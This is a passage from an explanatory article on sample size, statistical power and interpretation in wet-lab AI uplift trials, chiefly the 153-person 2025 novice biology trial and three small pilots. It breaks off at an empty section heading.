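# Sample size, cost and statistical power in replications of wet-lab AI uplift trials

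## What an uplift trial measures and what statistical power means

A wet-lab uplift trial measures how much access to an AI model improves people's performance in a wet lab, a laboratory where they handle liquids, cells and reagents. Researchers randomly assign novices to two groups, or arms, and give both the same tasks. The LLM arm may use large language models (LLMs, the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and the internet, while the Internet arm may use only the internet. Uplift is the improvement that comes from the models, and the difference between the two arms' success rates is an estimate of it. Random assignment justifies this estimate because the arms then differ in talent, patience and prior experience only by chance.

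Most of the interest in these trials comes from biosecurity, because governments and AI companies want to know whether a model could help an untrained person do work that used to need a skilled biologist. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such trial so far, with 153 participants, and its rules are fairly representative. The trial excluded anyone with more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Firewalls blocked chatbots and AI search summaries in the Internet arm, and nobody in either arm could email or message an outside expert. Staff gave participants a goal but no protocol. Participants succeeded if a sample they submitted met a measurable standard, such as a minimum share of living cells. The people who measured the samples did not know which arm they came from.

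An uplift trial measures many outcomes, so its planners choose one in advance, called the primary endpoint, as the basis for the main conclusion. Otherwise they could base it on whichever task happened to give a favorable result.

### Why the tasks are physical

AI models now beat experts on most written biology tests. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the 153-person trial, wrote in a 2026 post for METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions from their own specialties. When models scored below experts, a company could cite the low scores as a reason not to worry. Companies can no longer use the scores to rule out risk, but high scores don't establish that a novice with the same model could do the lab work.

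Written tasks done by people have the same limitation. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), novices had up to 13 hours to work on biology problems that they could solve at a desk. Novices with LLMs were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and they beat experts without LLMs on three of four tests. That uplift is very large, but the study involved no laboratory work. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing, such as how to keep a culture sterile or judge by eye whether cells are healthy. Someone may read a model's perfect description of such a skill and still be unable to perform it.

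Righetti points out that a physical trial measures the combination of a model's capability and the participants' ability to use it. Zhang and colleagues found that LLMs working alone often scored higher than novices working with LLMs, so the novices were not getting as much from the models as they could have. A disappointing trial result may therefore come from a weak model or from users who ask it the wrong things, and success rates alone cannot distinguish the two.

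*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists several conflicting uses of the word "uplift". The UK AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors performing harmful tasks, while OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the change from one model version to the next. Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, argue that the meaning should follow from an explicit account of who might do what harm, and that a good study would take several measurements along a protocol. For the statistics, the difference between the arms needs to refer to a stated outcome, and it can be zero or negative.

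### Rates, differences and ratios

In a hypothetical trial with 100 people in each arm, five in the Internet arm and ten in the LLM arm complete the task.

The control rate is the share of the Internet arm that succeeds, here 5%. The risk difference is the AI arm's success rate minus the control rate, 10% minus 5%, or 5 percentage points. The term "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome was often death, but here the outcome is success. The risk ratio is the AI arm's rate divided by the control rate, which gives 2. The odds ratio is the AI arm's odds of success divided by the Internet arm's, where odds are successes divided by failures. That is 10/90 divided by 5/95, or about 2.1.

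If AI raises a novice's chance of success from 5% to 10%, it is accurate to report either that AI doubled the chance or that it made no difference to 95 people in every 100. The ratio matters more if the concern is a large number of people trying, since twice as many would succeed, while the difference matters more for judging what one novice gains. A rise from 40% to 80% has the same risk ratio of 2, but the difference is 40 points and the odds ratio is 6. The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio only when successes are rare, so readers who mistake an odds ratio for a risk ratio will badly overrate some results.

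### What chance can do

Luck alone could produce five successes against ten. If access to the models had no effect, the same 15 people would have succeeded whichever arm they were in, and random assignment would put ten or more of them in the LLM arm about 14% of the time. That 14% is the P value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no effect and every other assumption behind the calculation held. By convention, researchers call a result "statistically significant" when P is 0.05 or less, so this one is not significant.

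The calculation above is a one-sided test, because it counts only the splits that favor the LLM arm. A two-sided test would also count splits with ten or more of the 15 in the Internet arm, and P would be 0.28. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) considers a one-sided test appropriate when the question has a direction, as "does AI help?" does. Readers still need to know which test the researchers used, because the same data can be statistically significant on one and not on the other.

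A P value is calculated by assuming that AI has no effect, so a P value of 0.14 does not mean there is a 14% chance that AI has no effect.

A confidence interval is more helpful because it gives the range of true effects compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. For the invented trial, the standard approximation gives a risk difference between about −2 and +12 percentage points, so the data fit a small harm, no effect, or an effect that more than triples the control rate. The 95% is the share of intervals that would contain the true value over many valid studies, not the probability that this one does.

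### Power, and how many participants it takes

Power is the probability that a trial gives a statistically significant result if an effect of a stated size is real. A trial with 80% power will miss a real effect of that size one time in five. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a trial of a given size would detect with a stated power, usually 80%. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, distinguish planned power, which depends on the effect researchers assumed beforehand, from actual power, which depends on the true effect. Actual power is unknown and can be far lower than planned power.

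For two success rates, the usual formula for the number of people is

n per arm = (z_alpha + z_beta)² × [p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2)] / (p1 − p2)²

Here p1 is the control rate and p2 is the success rate that the planners expect in the LLM arm. The term z_alpha sets how strict the test is, at 1.645 for a one-sided 5% test and 1.96 for a two-sided one. The term z_beta sets the power, at 0.84 for 80% and 1.28 for 90%. The square bracket measures how much the success counts would vary by chance. The denominator is the square of the risk difference, so halving the difference while the bracket stays the same quadruples the number of people needed.

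Suppose planners expect success rates of 20% in the Internet arm and 40% in the LLM arm, and want 80% power with a one-sided test at the 5% level. The number of people needed per arm is (1.645 + 0.84)² × (0.16 + 0.24) / (0.40 − 0.20)², which is roughly 6.18 × 10, or about 62. For 90% power, each arm needs about 86.

With the planning figures of Hong and colleagues (18.8% against 40.4%, one-sided 5%, 90% power), this formula gives 72 per arm. They reported approximately 75, which a slightly different version of the formula gives. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about AI's effects. As a two-sided test, that would raise the 62 in the example to about 133.

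### Why rare successes are the problem

The next table applies the formula to three hypothetical trials. In each, the LLM doubles the success rate, and the trial uses a one-sided 5% test with 80% power.

| Internet arm | LLM arm | People needed per arm | Successes expected in both arms together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 62 | 37 |
| 5% | 10% | about 340 | 51 |
| 2% | 4% | about 900 | 54 |

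The required number of participants rises almost fifteenfold, but the required number of successes hardly changes, levelling off at about 56 when success is rarer still. To detect a doubling in the success rate, a trial needs roughly 40 to 55 successes and enough participants to produce them.

Enlarging both arms of a trial does not narrow the confidence interval for the risk ratio if none of the extra participants succeed. In the trial with 5 successes against 10, each arm had 100 people, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.7 to 5.6. If the same 5 and 10 successes had come from arms of 1,000 people, the interval would run from about 0.7 to 5.8. The 900 additional people in each arm all failed, so they add almost no information about whether the LLM doubles the chance of success.

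They do give some information about the risk difference, which would now lie between roughly −0.3 and +1.3 percentage points. So a very large trial with a handful of successes can show that few novices succeed in either arm, but not whether AI multiplies their chance of success. A trial with a few dozen people and a handful of successes can't show either.

A well-planned trial can also end up underpowered because the control rate is lower than expected. For example, planners might choose the sample size for a control rate of 20%, but the task turns out to be so hard that the rate is 5%. With 100 people per arm, the formula gives about 38% power to detect an increase from 5% to 10%, so the trial would probably miss a true doubling. Even this figure is somewhat too high, because the formula relies on an approximation that works poorly with few successes.

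### Three possible results of a replication

A replication is a new trial that tests the result of an earlier one. It can support the earlier result, contradict it, or be inconclusive, and a P value alone is not enough to tell which.

Suppose an earlier trial reported an uplift of 20 percentage points. Before the replication starts, its planners agree that any effect smaller than 5 points in either direction would be negligible. That limit is the equivalence margin. If the replication's confidence interval runs from +8 to +30 points, it supports the earlier result. An interval from −4 to +4 contradicts the earlier result, because it excludes 20 points and every other effect that is not negligible. An interval from −6 to +24 is inconclusive, because it includes both zero and 20 points.

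Both replications would count as "not significant" because their intervals, −4 to +4 and −6 to +24, include zero. The first is strong evidence against a meaningful uplift, while the second provides almost no evidence.

A trial that finds no significant difference has not shown that there is none. Altman and Bland made this point about medical trials in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (1995), using a comparison of two treatments for bleeding veins in the gullet. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100, which left a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference they cared about was real. They found no significant difference and concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the confidence interval allowed a gap of up to 20 percentage points in cure rates. Altman and Bland's 2004 letter to the same journal, *Confidence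 intervals illuminate absence of evidence*, describes the same mistake in a trial whose researchers called an operation ineffective when the data were compatible with an 18-point reduction in risk.

How a report presents a non-significant result affects how often readers mistake it for evidence of no effect. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, review research on Australian students in which 39% took a non-significant result to mean "no effect", compared with 13% when the students saw confidence intervals instead.

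When the earlier trial found no significant difference, a narrow interval around zero in the replication supports that result, a clearly positive interval contradicts it, and a wide interval is still inconclusive. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2024), in *Replication of null results*, warn against counting two non-significant results as agreement, because researchers could then "confirm" nearly any null result by running a replication too small to detect an effect. They recommend, among other methods, an equivalence test, in which researchers claim that an effect is absent only if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely inside the margin.

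A significant trial followed by a non-significant one also doesn't prove that the two conflict. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if an effect is real and two trials each have 80% power, only one of them will reach significance about one time in three. The proper check is to estimate the difference between the two trials' results, with its own confidence interval. A failed replication can also be weak evidence against an effect. For an experimental economics result with P = 0.05, Vu and Faridani estimate that a failed replication of the same size raises the probability of a near-zero true effect only from 0.16 to 0.21, while a successful one lowers it to 0.02.

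## The 153-person trial of 2025

The largest wet-lab uplift trial so far ran from June 26 to August 22, 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Active Site, a nonprofit then called Panoplia Laboratories, ran it with money from two philanthropic funders and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI companies. The planning figures implied that about 45 participants would complete the sequence of tasks behind the main conclusion. Only nine did, of whom five had used the internet alone and four had also used AI models. Most of the trial's limits come from that shortfall.

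### Design

Hong and colleagues recruited adults around Boston who could spare eight weeks. Most were undergraduates (81%), half came from biological fields, and 84% scored 10 or below on a 30-point survey of biology experience. Everyone took a four-hour course on using LLMs. An independent statistician then used a program to assign 76 people to the Internet arm and 77 to the LLM arm. Each arm worked in its own space, in 39 four-hour sessions.

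Participants in the LLM arm could use any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. GPT-5 became available six weeks into the trial and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before it ended, so the trial measured the effect of a changing mix of mid-2025 models.

The trial had five tasks: micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the team used low-risk materials and a virus that does not cause disease. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production formed the "core sequence", and the primary endpoint was the share of each arm that completed all three. Participants could attempt a task as often as they liked, but they could not start virus production until they had succeeded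 at cell culture, and RNA quantification opened only at session 23.

Participants knew which arm they were in, because a chatbot can't be hidden from its user, but almost no one else knew. Two couriers, who had no part in the scoring or analysis, collected samples under code names and mixed the two arms' samples before handing them on. Four people in the Internet arm admitted using an AI tool at some point, and excluding them did not change the conclusions.

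Twenty-five participants quit or missed more than four sessions. The team kept them in the main analysis and counted them as not completing, including two people in the LLM arm who left within 48 hours without opening a model. This preserves the two groups formed by random assignment. A secondary "per-protocol" analysis covers only the 128 who attended regularly, 64 in each arm.

The team also changed some of the standards for success. So few people passed micropipetting at first that on day 2 the team added an easier standard for moving on to the next tasks. Before anyone had submitted a cloning sample, it lowered the amount of material required for a partial success in cloning. The most important change came after the last session, when the team cut the threshold for virus production to a fifth of its original value. Participants had received only small amounts of starting material, and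 the new threshold matched what staff could achieve. Virus production is part of the primary endpoint, so this change could only add successes to it. The team made the change before the analysts learned who was in which arm, so nobody could have used it to favor one side. A replication that kept the original threshold would probably have a lower success rate in the control arm, and its planners would need to allow for that.

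### The power plan

Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations of the core sequence. The table lists the success rates they assumed alongside those they observed.

| Task | Internet arm, assumed | Internet arm, observed | LLM arm, assumed | LLM arm, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
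| Virus production | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

The team assumed a gap of 21.6 percentage points and calculated that it needed about 75 people per arm for 90% power. It aimed for 160 in all, to allow for dropouts, and enrolled 153.

Enrollment nearly matched the plan, but success rates for molecular cloning and virus production were each less than a third of the rate assumed for the Internet arm. Anyone who failed either task failed the primary endpoint. The Internet arm's success rate for cell culture was within about two percentage points of the assumption, although the paper's discussion describes it as much higher than anticipated.

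The team had also assumed a moderate correlation between success at cell culture and success at virus production, because someone who is good at one is likely to be good at the other. If it had assumed that success on each task was independent, the planned rates would have been about 13% and 31% instead of 18.8% and 40.4%. In the trial itself, successes seem to have been strongly clustered in the same people. Multiplying the three observed rates in the Internet arm gives 1.2%, or about one person out of 76, but five people completed the sequence. A few capable novices completed nearly every task, and most of the others got stuck at cloning or earlier. Without that clustering, the trial might have had two or three successes to analyze.

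### What forecasters expected

The plan was not unusually optimistic. In August 2025 Active Site approached the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed 77 people before the results were known: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the median answers. The last column below is calculated with the sample-size formula given earlier, using a one-sided 5% test and 90% power.

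| Source of the figures | Internet arm | LLM arm | Difference | Ratio | People needed per arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The team's plan | 18.8% | 40.4% | 21.6 points | 2.1 | 72 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 15 points | 2.3 | about 115 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 8 points | 2.0 | about 280 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 10 points | 1.3 | about 385 |
| Observed result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 points | 0.79 | n/a |

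Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups of forecasters are noisy, which is unavoidable with only 17 virologists. Still, the superforecasters' prediction for the Internet arm was close to the actual result, and a trial planned using their forecasts would have needed almost four times as many people. Active Site asked for the forecasts when the trial was nearly over, too late to use them in planning. A survey like this costs little compared with eight weeks of laboratory work, and the planners of a replication could run one before they set the sample size.

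### Nine successes

In the Internet arm, 5 of 76 people (6.6%) succeeded on the primary endpoint, compared with 4 of 77 (5.2%) in the LLM arm. The one-sided P value is 0.759, meaning that if the models made no difference, random assignment would produce a result at least this favorable to the LLM arm about three times in four.

With numbers this small, one or two lucky participants could swing the result, as Active Site's plain-language account, *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, acknowledges. Two more successes in the LLM arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18, reversing its direction, and two fewer would have moved it to 0.39.

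With 5 successes in the Internet arm, the LLM arm would have needed 13 successes out of 77 (16.9%) for a significant result, which is 2.6 times the Internet rate and 10 points above it. Thirteen successes give P = 0.041, while 12 give P = 0.064. An observed doubling of the success rate would therefore not have been statistically significant, even in a trial that seemed large by the standards of this field.

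### Why the team changed its test

Those P values come from Fisher's exact test. The team had planned a one-sided z-test in its preregistration, the public record of the design filed before the trial began. It switched to a one-sided Fisher test in the statistical analysis plan, filed after the trial had started but before unblinding, because there were too few successes for the z-test to be reliable.

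A z-test assumes that chance variation in the difference between two success rates follows a bell curve. This approximation works well with dozens of successes but badly with nine. Fisher's test instead calculates directly how often random assignment alone would split the successes at least as favorably to the LLM arm.

Fisher's exact test has less power than the z-test because it is stricter than its nominal 5% level. Successes come in whole numbers, so the P value moves in jumps, which are large when successes are few. With 5 successes in the Internet arm, going from 12 to 13 successes in the other arm lowers the P value from 0.064 to 0.041. If both arms truly had a success rate of 6.6%, a Fisher test at the 5% level would give a false positive only about 2% of the time, and this strictness makes it miss more real effects. The z-test would have counted 12 successes as significant (P = 0.038),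 but its false-positive rate would have been nearly 6%.

The change of test did not affect the conclusion, because the z-test would have given a P value of about 0.64. The team also made the change before seeing which arm had won, so it could not have picked a test because it favored its hypothesis.

### How much power the trial really had

Given the low success rate in the Internet arm (6.6%), Hong and colleagues estimated afterward that the trial had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2 and 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. These odds ratios correspond to success rates of 12.3% and 17.4% in the LLM arm, or risk ratios of about 1.9 and 2.7.

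Statisticians often object to calculating "observed power" after a trial has finished, which means entering the effect the trial found into the power formula as though it were the true effect. The result adds no information because it is the P value in another form, and a large P value always produces low observed power. In this trial the LLM arm did slightly worse than the Internet arm, so the observed power of a test for whether AI helps would be below 5%. Readers could not learn anything about the quality of the design from that figure.

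Hong and colleagues took only the control rate from their data and chose the effect sizes themselves, rather than basing them on the observed gap between the arms. Their 36% would be the same whether the LLM arm had produced no successes or forty. Their calculation repeats the original power calculation with a corrected control rate.

Even so, the two figures are probably too high, since they are close to what the abandoned z-test would give. Summing the probabilities of every possible pair of success counts gives the Fisher test a power of roughly 24% for an odds ratio of 2 and 59% for an odds ratio of 3. The control rate is also uncertain, because 5 successes out of 76 are compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 14%. Whichever figure is right, the trial was more likely than not to miss an effect that nearly doubled novices' chances of success.

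### A large gain excluded, a doubling still possible

The 95% confidence interval runs from −9.9 to +6.9 percentage points for the risk difference and from 0.24 to 2.62 for the risk ratio.

The difference interval excludes the 21.6 points in the team's plan, the 15 points that forecasters expected, and the 8 points implied by the superforecasters, who were the most cautious group. Righetti, in his post for METR (2026), gives 15 points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find. The 2025 trial is fairly strong evidence that mid-2025 models did not provide an uplift that large under these conditions.

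The interval for the ratio of success rates includes almost every effect that anyone had predicted. The plan assumed that models would multiply the success rate by 2.1, and the forecasters' medians imply a factor of 2.3. Both values are inside the interval, and so is a three-quarters reduction in the success rate.

Both statements can be true because the starting rate is so low. Doubling 6.6% adds only 6.6 percentage points, just below the upper limit of 6.9. If the true control rate were 3%, doubling it would add 3 points, well within the limit. The 144 failures keep the interval for the difference narrow, but the ratio is estimated from only nine successes.

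The paper's abstract concludes that the models "did not substantially increase novice completion of complex laboratory procedures". That is fair if "substantially" refers to percentage points, but the trial does not rule out a relative increase of up to 2.6 times.

Parry and colleagues asked forecasters for the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Among the 65 who answered again after learning the trial's result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small change seems about right, since the trial ruled out large gains but not moderate ones.

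### Cell culture

The strongest sign of uplift came from cell culture, a prespecified secondary outcome, where 53 of 77 people in the LLM arm succeeded (68.8%) compared with 42 of 76 in the Internet arm (55.3%). The difference was 13.6 percentage points (interval −1.8 to +28.1, P = 0.059).

Two other analyses of the same task did reach significance. Among regular attenders, 51 of 64 succeeded with models and 40 of 64 without (P = 0.025). The LLM arm also succeeded about six days earlier on average, counting only time within the trial (P = 0.02). The median successful participant needed three attempts with models and four without. Hong and colleagues planned the timing analysis before unblinding but labeled it exploratory.

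The team tested four secondary outcomes and did not adjust for multiple comparisons. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant about 19% of the time. The per-protocol comparison also loses some of the protection of random assignment, because participants decide whether to keep attending after they know their arm. Models probably did help with cell culture, but a replication that treated 13.6 points as an established effect would be relying on the most favorable of several results.

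The cell culture results also show how much the choice of endpoint matters. Success rates were near the middle of the scale, so over the same eight weeks, the same participants had 95 successes in cell culture and nine in the core sequence.

### The pooled estimate

Hong and colleagues tried to recover some information by combining all five tasks in one statistical model. They chose this analysis post hoc, after seeing how little they could learn from the primary endpoint. The model is Bayesian, which means it starts from a loose assumption about which effects are plausible and updates it with the data. It is also hierarchical, so each task gets its own effect, but the estimates for tasks with few successes move toward the average of the others. A separate term for each participant accounts for some people being better at all the tasks.

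For completing the core sequence, the statistical model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35. This interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value if the model and its starting assumptions are right. For a "typical" task of this kind that was not in the trial, the ratio is 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI models help at all is 85.5%. The interval for the primary endpoint has the same upper limit of 2.62 by coincidence, as the two intervals describe different quantities.

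Active Site reports its "best estimate" of uplift for the average novice as 0.69 to 2.4 times, directly after the primary result. That range comes from the post hoc model. The trial's direct comparison of the two arms gives a wider range, 0.24 to 2.62.

The credibility of the narrower range depends on whether the five tasks are similar enough to inform one another. About 78% of all task successes came from micropipetting and cell culture, the two easiest tasks, so the model's estimates for cloning and virus production rely heavily on tasks that novices could already do. The observed ratio was 0.85 for cloning (interval 0.42 to 1.69) and 1.54 for virus production (interval 0.72 to 3.29). These intervals are too wide to show whether the tasks behave alike.

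### Progress through the steps

In a completion rate, a participant who fails on the last step of a task counts the same as one who never starts, so the team also recorded how far each person got in every task except micropipetting, over 22 steps in all. The LLM arm was ahead at every step except the final one of molecular cloning. Active Site's summary reports 16 of 17 steps instead of 21 of 22, and 17 is the number of steps in the three core tasks alone.

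The 22 steps are not separate tests, so a lead at 21 of them is weaker evidence than it looks. Everyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has passed the four before it, so a few people who start early and keep going can put their arm ahead at every step. The team's statistical model of progress allows for this by treating each person's furthest step as a single result. For each of the four tasks, the model gives a probability between 81% and 96% that LLM access helped people get further. The paper does not list this analysis among its pre-specified outcomes, and it describes the finding as exploratory.

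The evidence is weaker on a simpler measure of partial progress that the team had preregistered, a "milestone" for each task. The LLM arm did better on three of the four milestones, by 5 to 11 percentage points, and the two arms were nearly equal on virus production. None of the differences was significant. The largest ratio between the arms was for RNA quantification, where 18.2% of the LLM arm and 9.2% of the Internet arm reached the milestone. The interval for that ratio was 0.87 to 4.55.

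Participants' chat records suggest why the LLM arm's head start did not lead to more finished tasks. In molecular cloning, the LLM arm first requested materials sooner than the Internet arm, but it requested the correct ones at about the same rate, because the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents. Both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Forty percent of the LLM arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask what went wrong with an experiment.

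The trial was also inconclusive about whether people who used the models more were more likely to succeed at cell culture. The odds ratio for heavier use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73, which fits a strong link about as well as no link. Hong and colleagues report that heavier users were no more likely to succeed, and they take this as evidence against a simple link between use and success.

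### Later trials

No other wet-lab trial of this size appears to have come out since February 2026. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, discusses the trial alongside the study by Zhang and colleagues, but that study's 57 novices worked at computers. *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, November 2026), a reanalysis of the trial's chat transcripts, still describes uplift studies with newer models as future work. Righetti has proposed running a trial like this one roughly every six months, although this one cost $1.9 million.

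For now, the only control rate from a full-size trial is the Internet arm's 5 out of 76 (6.6%). Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to predict the results of a repeat with newer models. After learning the 2025 result, the median forecaster expected 7% of the LLM arm to complete the core sequence in 2026 and 11% in 2030. If the Internet arm stayed at 6.6%, the expected difference in 2026 would be less than half a percentage point.

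## Pilot trials with ten or fewer participants

Apart from the 153-person trial, the public evidence on novices using AI models in a real laboratory comes from three much smaller studies, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute. Hong and colleagues cite all three and describe such studies as pilot-scale (ten participants or fewer), short, or both. Only the Los Alamos team published enough detail for others to check its results.

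### The Los Alamos pilot

In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory announced a joint study that would test both experts and novices using GPT-4o. The laboratory wanted to "quantify" how much the model helped. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, by Ethan Romero-Severson and colleagues, describes the more modest study that followed. The researchers randomly assigned ten laboratory employees with no wet-lab experience to two groups, five with ChatGPT o1 plus the internet and five with the internet alone.

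The task took about three days. On day one, participants put a ready-made plasmid (a small ring of DNA) into *E. coli* and spread the bacteria on plates where only those carrying the plasmid would grow. On day two, they picked a colony, grew it to the right density and added a chemical that makes the bacteria produce proinsulin, the precursor of insulin. On day three, they collected the cells for mass spectrometry, a technique that identifies proteins from the masses of their fragments. Anyone who failed could try once more.

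On the first attempt, one of five people in the Internet arm finished all three days, compared with three of five in the LLM arm. The results for each participant show that two of the four people who had failed in the Internet arm succeeded on the second attempt, bringing that arm's total to three of five. The paper's text gives the same total but mistakenly reports only "one additional" success, which would make two of five.

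In those individual results, one person in each arm finished every step but produced no detectable proinsulin. The team defined success as detecting proinsulin, so the final count is two successes against three. The P values below come from a one-sided Fisher test.

| Outcome | Internet arm | LLM arm | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.26 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0.50 |
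| Produced detectable proinsulin | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 0.50 |

The first-attempt result favors the LLM arm most and is probably also the least confounded. Before a second attempt, an expert briefly advised participants on how to proceed, so the later successes reflect some human coaching. Conditions for the second attempt may also have differed between the arms, since two people in the Internet arm seem to have resumed at day two, while both people in the LLM arm who tried again repeated day one.

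With five people per arm, there are 36 possible combinations of success counts, and only three would be statistically significant in favor of AI: 0 against 4, 0 against 5, and 1 against 5. The LLM arm therefore needs at least four more successes than the control arm. If the true success rates were 20% and 60%, as on the first attempt, a trial of this size would reach significance about 14% of the time.

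The Los Alamos team acknowledges that the study was too small for statistical significance and calls its results "consistent with skills-based uplift occurring". The 95% confidence interval for the first-attempt difference runs from about −16 to +73 percentage points, so the results are also consistent with no uplift and with moderate harm.

### Anthropic's eight participants

Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes in one paragraph a wet-lab trial that the company ran in 2024. Eight people worked through basic biology protocols, some with Claude and the others with only the internet. Anthropic saw no evidence of uplift and reports that everyone, including the internet-only group, did "surprisingly well on all tasks". The post does not give the size of each arm, the tasks, the version of Claude or any scores.

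If each arm had four people, the only significant result would have been four successes with Claude and none without. Because the internet-only group did well, no result in the Claude group could have produced a significant difference. Researchers call this a ceiling effect, where uplift is hard to detect because most of the control group can complete the task. Anthropic accepts that the pilot is not strong evidence either way.

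The company tentatively concluded from how well everyone performed that tacit knowledge may be less of a barrier than many people have suggested. Eight people can provide some evidence for that, since even a very small sample can contradict an extreme claim. If novices succeeded at a task only 10% of the time, three or more out of four would succeed in fewer than one in 200 such trials.

But the lesson applies only to the kind of task the pilot included, and Anthropic describes the pilot's protocols as fairly basic. In the 153-person trial, which Anthropic co-sponsored through the Frontier Model Forum, more than half of the Internet arm succeeded at cell culture but fewer than a fifth at cloning.

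### What the UK institute disclosed

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, devotes two sentences of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) to novices in the wet lab. It reports that novices with an LLM managed difficult laboratory tasks in its in-house studies, and that heavier users of the model were more likely to succeed. The chapter does not give the tasks, the success rate, the result of any control group or the number of participants, so the studies may have been larger than the other two pilots. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says the institute had previously shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies. AISI hopes to publish more of its laboratory results.

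Without a control group, novices' success with an LLM is not evidence of uplift, since novices without an LLM also succeeded at Los Alamos and Anthropic. The link between LLM use and success is also hard to interpret, because persistent people probably ask more questions and do better work, and people who get past the early steps have more to ask about. The 153-person trial looked for the same link in cell culture, but its estimate was too imprecise to be conclusive.

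AISI publishes one precise comparison, but it concerns writing protocols, not lab work. Non-experts using AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported this as "almost five times more likely" and added that AISI had tested the capability in a wet lab.

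An odds ratio of 4.7 can correspond to a much smaller risk ratio. If 40% of the internet group had written a feasible protocol, about 76% of the AI group would have done so, which is less than twice the share. The institute tested selected AI-generated protocols in the laboratory to check whether its scoring rubric was accurate. It did not test whether the novices could carry out the protocols they had written.

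### Description over power

After running volunteers through its protocol, the Los Alamos team concluded that seeking statistical power "does not make sense for uplift studies". The team thinks people vary too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a formal test to be reliable. It also argues that regulators and AI developers do not currently face a "go/no-go" decision that needs a single answer. It would prefer researchers to divide a protocol into segments, record whether people finish each segment in time and what mistakes they make, and give observers' notes on how participants use the model as much weight as the numbers.

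The best evidence for this position comes from the team's observations of volunteers. In early runs, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with voice and video, which often told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. They found the voice and camera distracting and ended up relying on text. The team switched to o1 with text prompts, which seemed to solve these problems, although users then complained that the long answers slowed them down. Success rates alone would not have revealed any of this. A small sample can show that a model sometimes refers to a button that doesn't exist, but estimating how often this happens requires a large one.

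The objections to hypothesis testing are weaker. The P value already accounts for the chance differences in talent and motivation that remain after random assignment. For a yes-or-no outcome, these differences don't increase the number of people a trial needs, because a 60% success rate produces the same chance variation whether everyone has a 60% chance or six people in ten always succeed. Measuring the outcomes is laborious but possible. Hong and colleagues scored coded samples by cell counts, DNA sequences and virus yield.

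Companies also make yes-or-no decisions about this risk. Anthropic switched on stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific education develop weapons. This partly supports the Los Alamos team, because Anthropic acted as a precaution and did not wait for a significant laboratory result. But to know whether the precaution was necessary, or whether it can safely be relaxed, a company needs an estimate of the size of the uplift, which observation alone cannot provide.

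The team does say that larger studies are better, all else being equal. It recommends large trials, perhaps run by a consortium, from which researchers could develop cheaper tests for later models. As a rule of thumb, it suggests that the number of people in the LLM arm should be about the inverse of the probability that a malicious actor would give up on the AI after a failure. For an actor with a 1% chance of giving up, that means at least 100 people.

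The rule is meant to let researchers catch successful uplift that happens about 1% of the time. But it uses one number for two different things, the chance that someone gives up and the chance that they succeed. Even if the two were equal, there would be only a 63% chance of at least one success among 100 people, and a 95% chance would take about 300. One success would show that the task is possible with AI, but not that AI made the difference.

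### Testing the protocol

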